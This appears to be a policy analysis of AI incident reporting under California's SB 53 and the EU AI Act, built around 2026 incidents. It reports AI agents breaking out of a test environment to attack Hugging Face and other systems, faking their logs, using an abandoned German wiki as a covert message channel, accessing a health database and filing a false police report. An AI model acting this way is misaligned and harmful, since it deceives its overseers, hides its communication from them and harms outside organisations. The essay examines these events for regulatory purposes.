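Snow spoke about two weeks before METR's findings came out. Faked logs and secret messages are much better evidence of deception than what Arnold and Llerena had in July, so the first condition now looks easier to satisfy. The third is still doubtful. In its November lawsuit, California contends that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). If that danger is as real as the state's lawyers claim, it is not obvious why the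 breach failed to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the lawsuit relies on other laws with lower thresholds. Still, they show that the word "materially" is open to wide disagreement, even within one state government.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition depends on facts that only an investigation can establish. A regulator usually cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much the risk has risen, until it has the details of the incident, which a report is meant to provide. They would make loss of control and theft of a model reportable even when nobody is harmed. They argue that the state laws could reasonably cover many more events because they require so little information in each report.

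They also doubt that such a brief report would have answered the important questions. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned those affected. They would give agencies the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate. To limit the burden, a company could file a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and could report less urgent events periodically.

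Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the California law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. These might have found the problem sooner, but nobody can know how companies and officials would have applied the bill. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the breach they publicly called for strengthening the existing law.

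Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She said no frontier company had met the existing law's thresholds when it was passed. An absence of reports therefore would not prove that companies were breaking the law, and legislators had no way to find out whether they were.

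### What OpenAI told the European Commission

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. But Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

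That exemption covers research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers apparently did not foresee agents breaking out of a closed test and affecting real systems, and MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the exemption would apply. The test may have become a real-world test when the agents reached the internet, or the exemption may still hold because OpenAI never intended a real-world test. On the second reading, a developer might have no duty to report what its most powerful models do before release, when it has often switched off their usual safeguards.

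OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. But Arnold and Llerena write that the agents ran on both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the exemption would be harder to apply to its part in the attack.

The German wiki case is less clear, because news outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's agents occupied the abandoned site for two months, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, took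 the report to be about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki.

Both outlets drew on the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which report Regnier meant. The Commission could easily clear this up by publishing even a list of the reports it receives, with dates. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, and the act's only deadline is "without undue delay", so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI complied. TNW noted that Reuters had found OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything.

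OpenAI may also not have been obliged to report anything. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code, but the code sets no obvious deadline for reporting when a model behaves in unintended ways but does no identifiable damage.

Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson was clearer about this incident, telling Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

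Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That inference is plausible, but a narrow interpretation may also be correct if OpenAI's account is right. Under a standard of proof as low as the one for device makers, OpenAI might well have had to report the researchers' allegations and correct the record if they proved false.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for more information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

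The AI Office can do this because its enforcement powers took effect in August. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine developers for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. California's emergency office has no comparable power under the reporting law.

### Disclosure without a clear duty

Companies disclosed some of the 2026 incidents themselves, even when they had no clear legal duty to do so. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack within five days, although it arguably had no duty to tell any state. It also notified the AI Office, though its legal duty to do so was at best uncertain. On 26 August it published a report on the breach, and it gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to study it. In September it disclosed six more incidents, as CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6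 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reported, and announced an internal framework for reporting such events faster. Anthropic and Meta also made incidents public.

This is much better than the device record would lead one to expect, given how long EndoVascular and Olympus kept information from the FDA.

But OpenAI's disclosures mostly followed someone else's. Hugging Face announced the July attack first, and outside researchers exposed the wiki and RubyGems incidents. OpenAI made its six further disclosures after weeks of press coverage, when regulators and legislators were already asking questions. A coalition of 15 states had demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). No one can know how much OpenAI would have published if Hugging Face had not detected the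 attack.

The outside investigation was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The period they studied ended three days before Hugging Face went public, so it may not have included the days when OpenAI learned of the attack and decided whom to tell, which matter most for judging whether a report is timely.

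An investigation on a company's own terms is a poor substitute for one by an inspector who can choose which files to open, but it can still produce valuable evidence. Without METR's work, the public might not know that the agents had faked their logs.

Other incidents came to light in the press. A lawsuit that four nonprofit organisations filed in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies lists several of them, citing news reports. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs describe agents that:

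- tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database;
- sent a false report to the Philadelphia police;
- got past a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia.

The plaintiffs cite news reports that attribute the library and Australian incidents to OpenAI's agents, and the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents to Anthropic's. None clearly meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody appears to have been injured. Some would also be easier for a victim to notice than others. A library may detect an attempted break-in, but a police officer who reads a false tip has no particular reason to suspect that an AI agent wrote it. In such cases, only the developer's records are likely to reveal the cause.

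Arnold and Llerena warned that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that disclose more will face more scrutiny. OpenAI has published more about its incidents than it had to, and it is the company California chose to sue. A mandatory system that applied equally to all developers would remove much of this disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI wants a stronger law.

### California's lawsuit

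California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

The most striking figure in the complaint is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It would be wrong to call all of these incidents secret. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so the share that the public knew about was at most:

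27 ÷ 80 = 34%

At least 53 of the 80 incidents were unknown to the public. That share does not measure how complete reporting was, because few if any of the 80 were legally reportable in California. The total also depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control and on what it noticed. The state has not published a list, so the total may include minor events that did no harm outside the company.

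The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53, the law that requires incident reports. The state's lawyers may have left out SB 53 because they shared the emergency office's view of the threshold, or for other reasons. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state can challenge OpenAI's public assurances about safety without showing that anyone was injured.

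California is asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The state could seek a much larger total by counting violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and the court orders could cost the company far more than the penalties.

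OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri added that the company took misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) seriously and would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta lend some support to the first point. But the problem being common does not show that OpenAI handled it properly, and the court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

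The two sides also disagree about how helpful OpenAI has been. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the state, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The messages suggest that OpenAI had told at least some outside organisations about incidents, though not necessarily the organisations its agents had attacked.

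California learned about the 80 incidents through an investigation that followed a public scandal. Even with a subpoena, which is a much stronger tool than a duty to file a short description, the state says it does not have the full list, and getting it through a lawsuit may take years.

### The changes California has proposed

Two days after the lawsuit, Governor Newsom's administration published recommended changes to the state's AI safety laws. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Companies would also need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down dangerous models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. Another change would let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

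The Governor of California justified the changes by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Three months earlier, in August, the emergency office had defended a threshold that kept the best known of these incidents out of the reporting system. The office was among the bodies consulted on the new proposals, so the state's position has changed considerably since then.

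These are recommendations, and California's reporting law has not changed. Requiring more incident reports would help only if the new definition covered losses of control that injure nobody. Independent testing during training could matter more, because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI's own research systems. However, its value would depend on whether testers could look for incidents the developer had missed, and whether the developer could limit them in the ways OpenAI limited METR and Redwood.

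### How the seven predictions have fared

Nobody outside the regulators and the companies has seen a report filed under the new laws, so most of the predictions drawn from medical devices cannot be tested properly yet. The public record supports these provisional results:

| Prediction | Result so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not recognise some reportable events | Partly borne out | OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack until the victim raised it, but the event was probably not reportable in California |
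| Developers will wrongly judge events to be below the threshold | Untested | California agreed that the Hugging Face breach was below it; the EU has not publicly ruled on RubyGems |
| Developers will date their discovery of incidents late | Untested, with warning signs | OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the public did, but no report with a discovery date is available |
| Reports will be thin | Untested | OpenAI's voluntary account went beyond what state law requires, though the AI Office wanted more |
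| A few companies will file most reports | Untested | Most of the publicly known incidents involve OpenAI, but no regulator has published counts by company |
| Reports will have no visible effect | Contradicted, tentatively, in Europe | The AI Office asked OpenAI for more information after it had reported the Hugging Face breach |
| Reports will surge after publicity | Borne out for voluntary disclosures | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed more incidents after the Hugging Face breach became public |

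The European result is tentative because the breach was already front-page news. The AI Office might have sent the same questions even if OpenAI had reported nothing. A better test would be whether a report alone leads the regulator to act on an incident the public has not heard of.

The second prediction was based on developers failing to report events because they misjudged them, as Philips appears to have done with complaints about its foam. In the Hugging Face case, the state accepted that no report was due, so even an honest and careful company could have chosen not to report it. Better enforcement of the existing law would not have changed that. California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, could show no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though one developer alone admitted that year to losing control of its agents more than 80 times.
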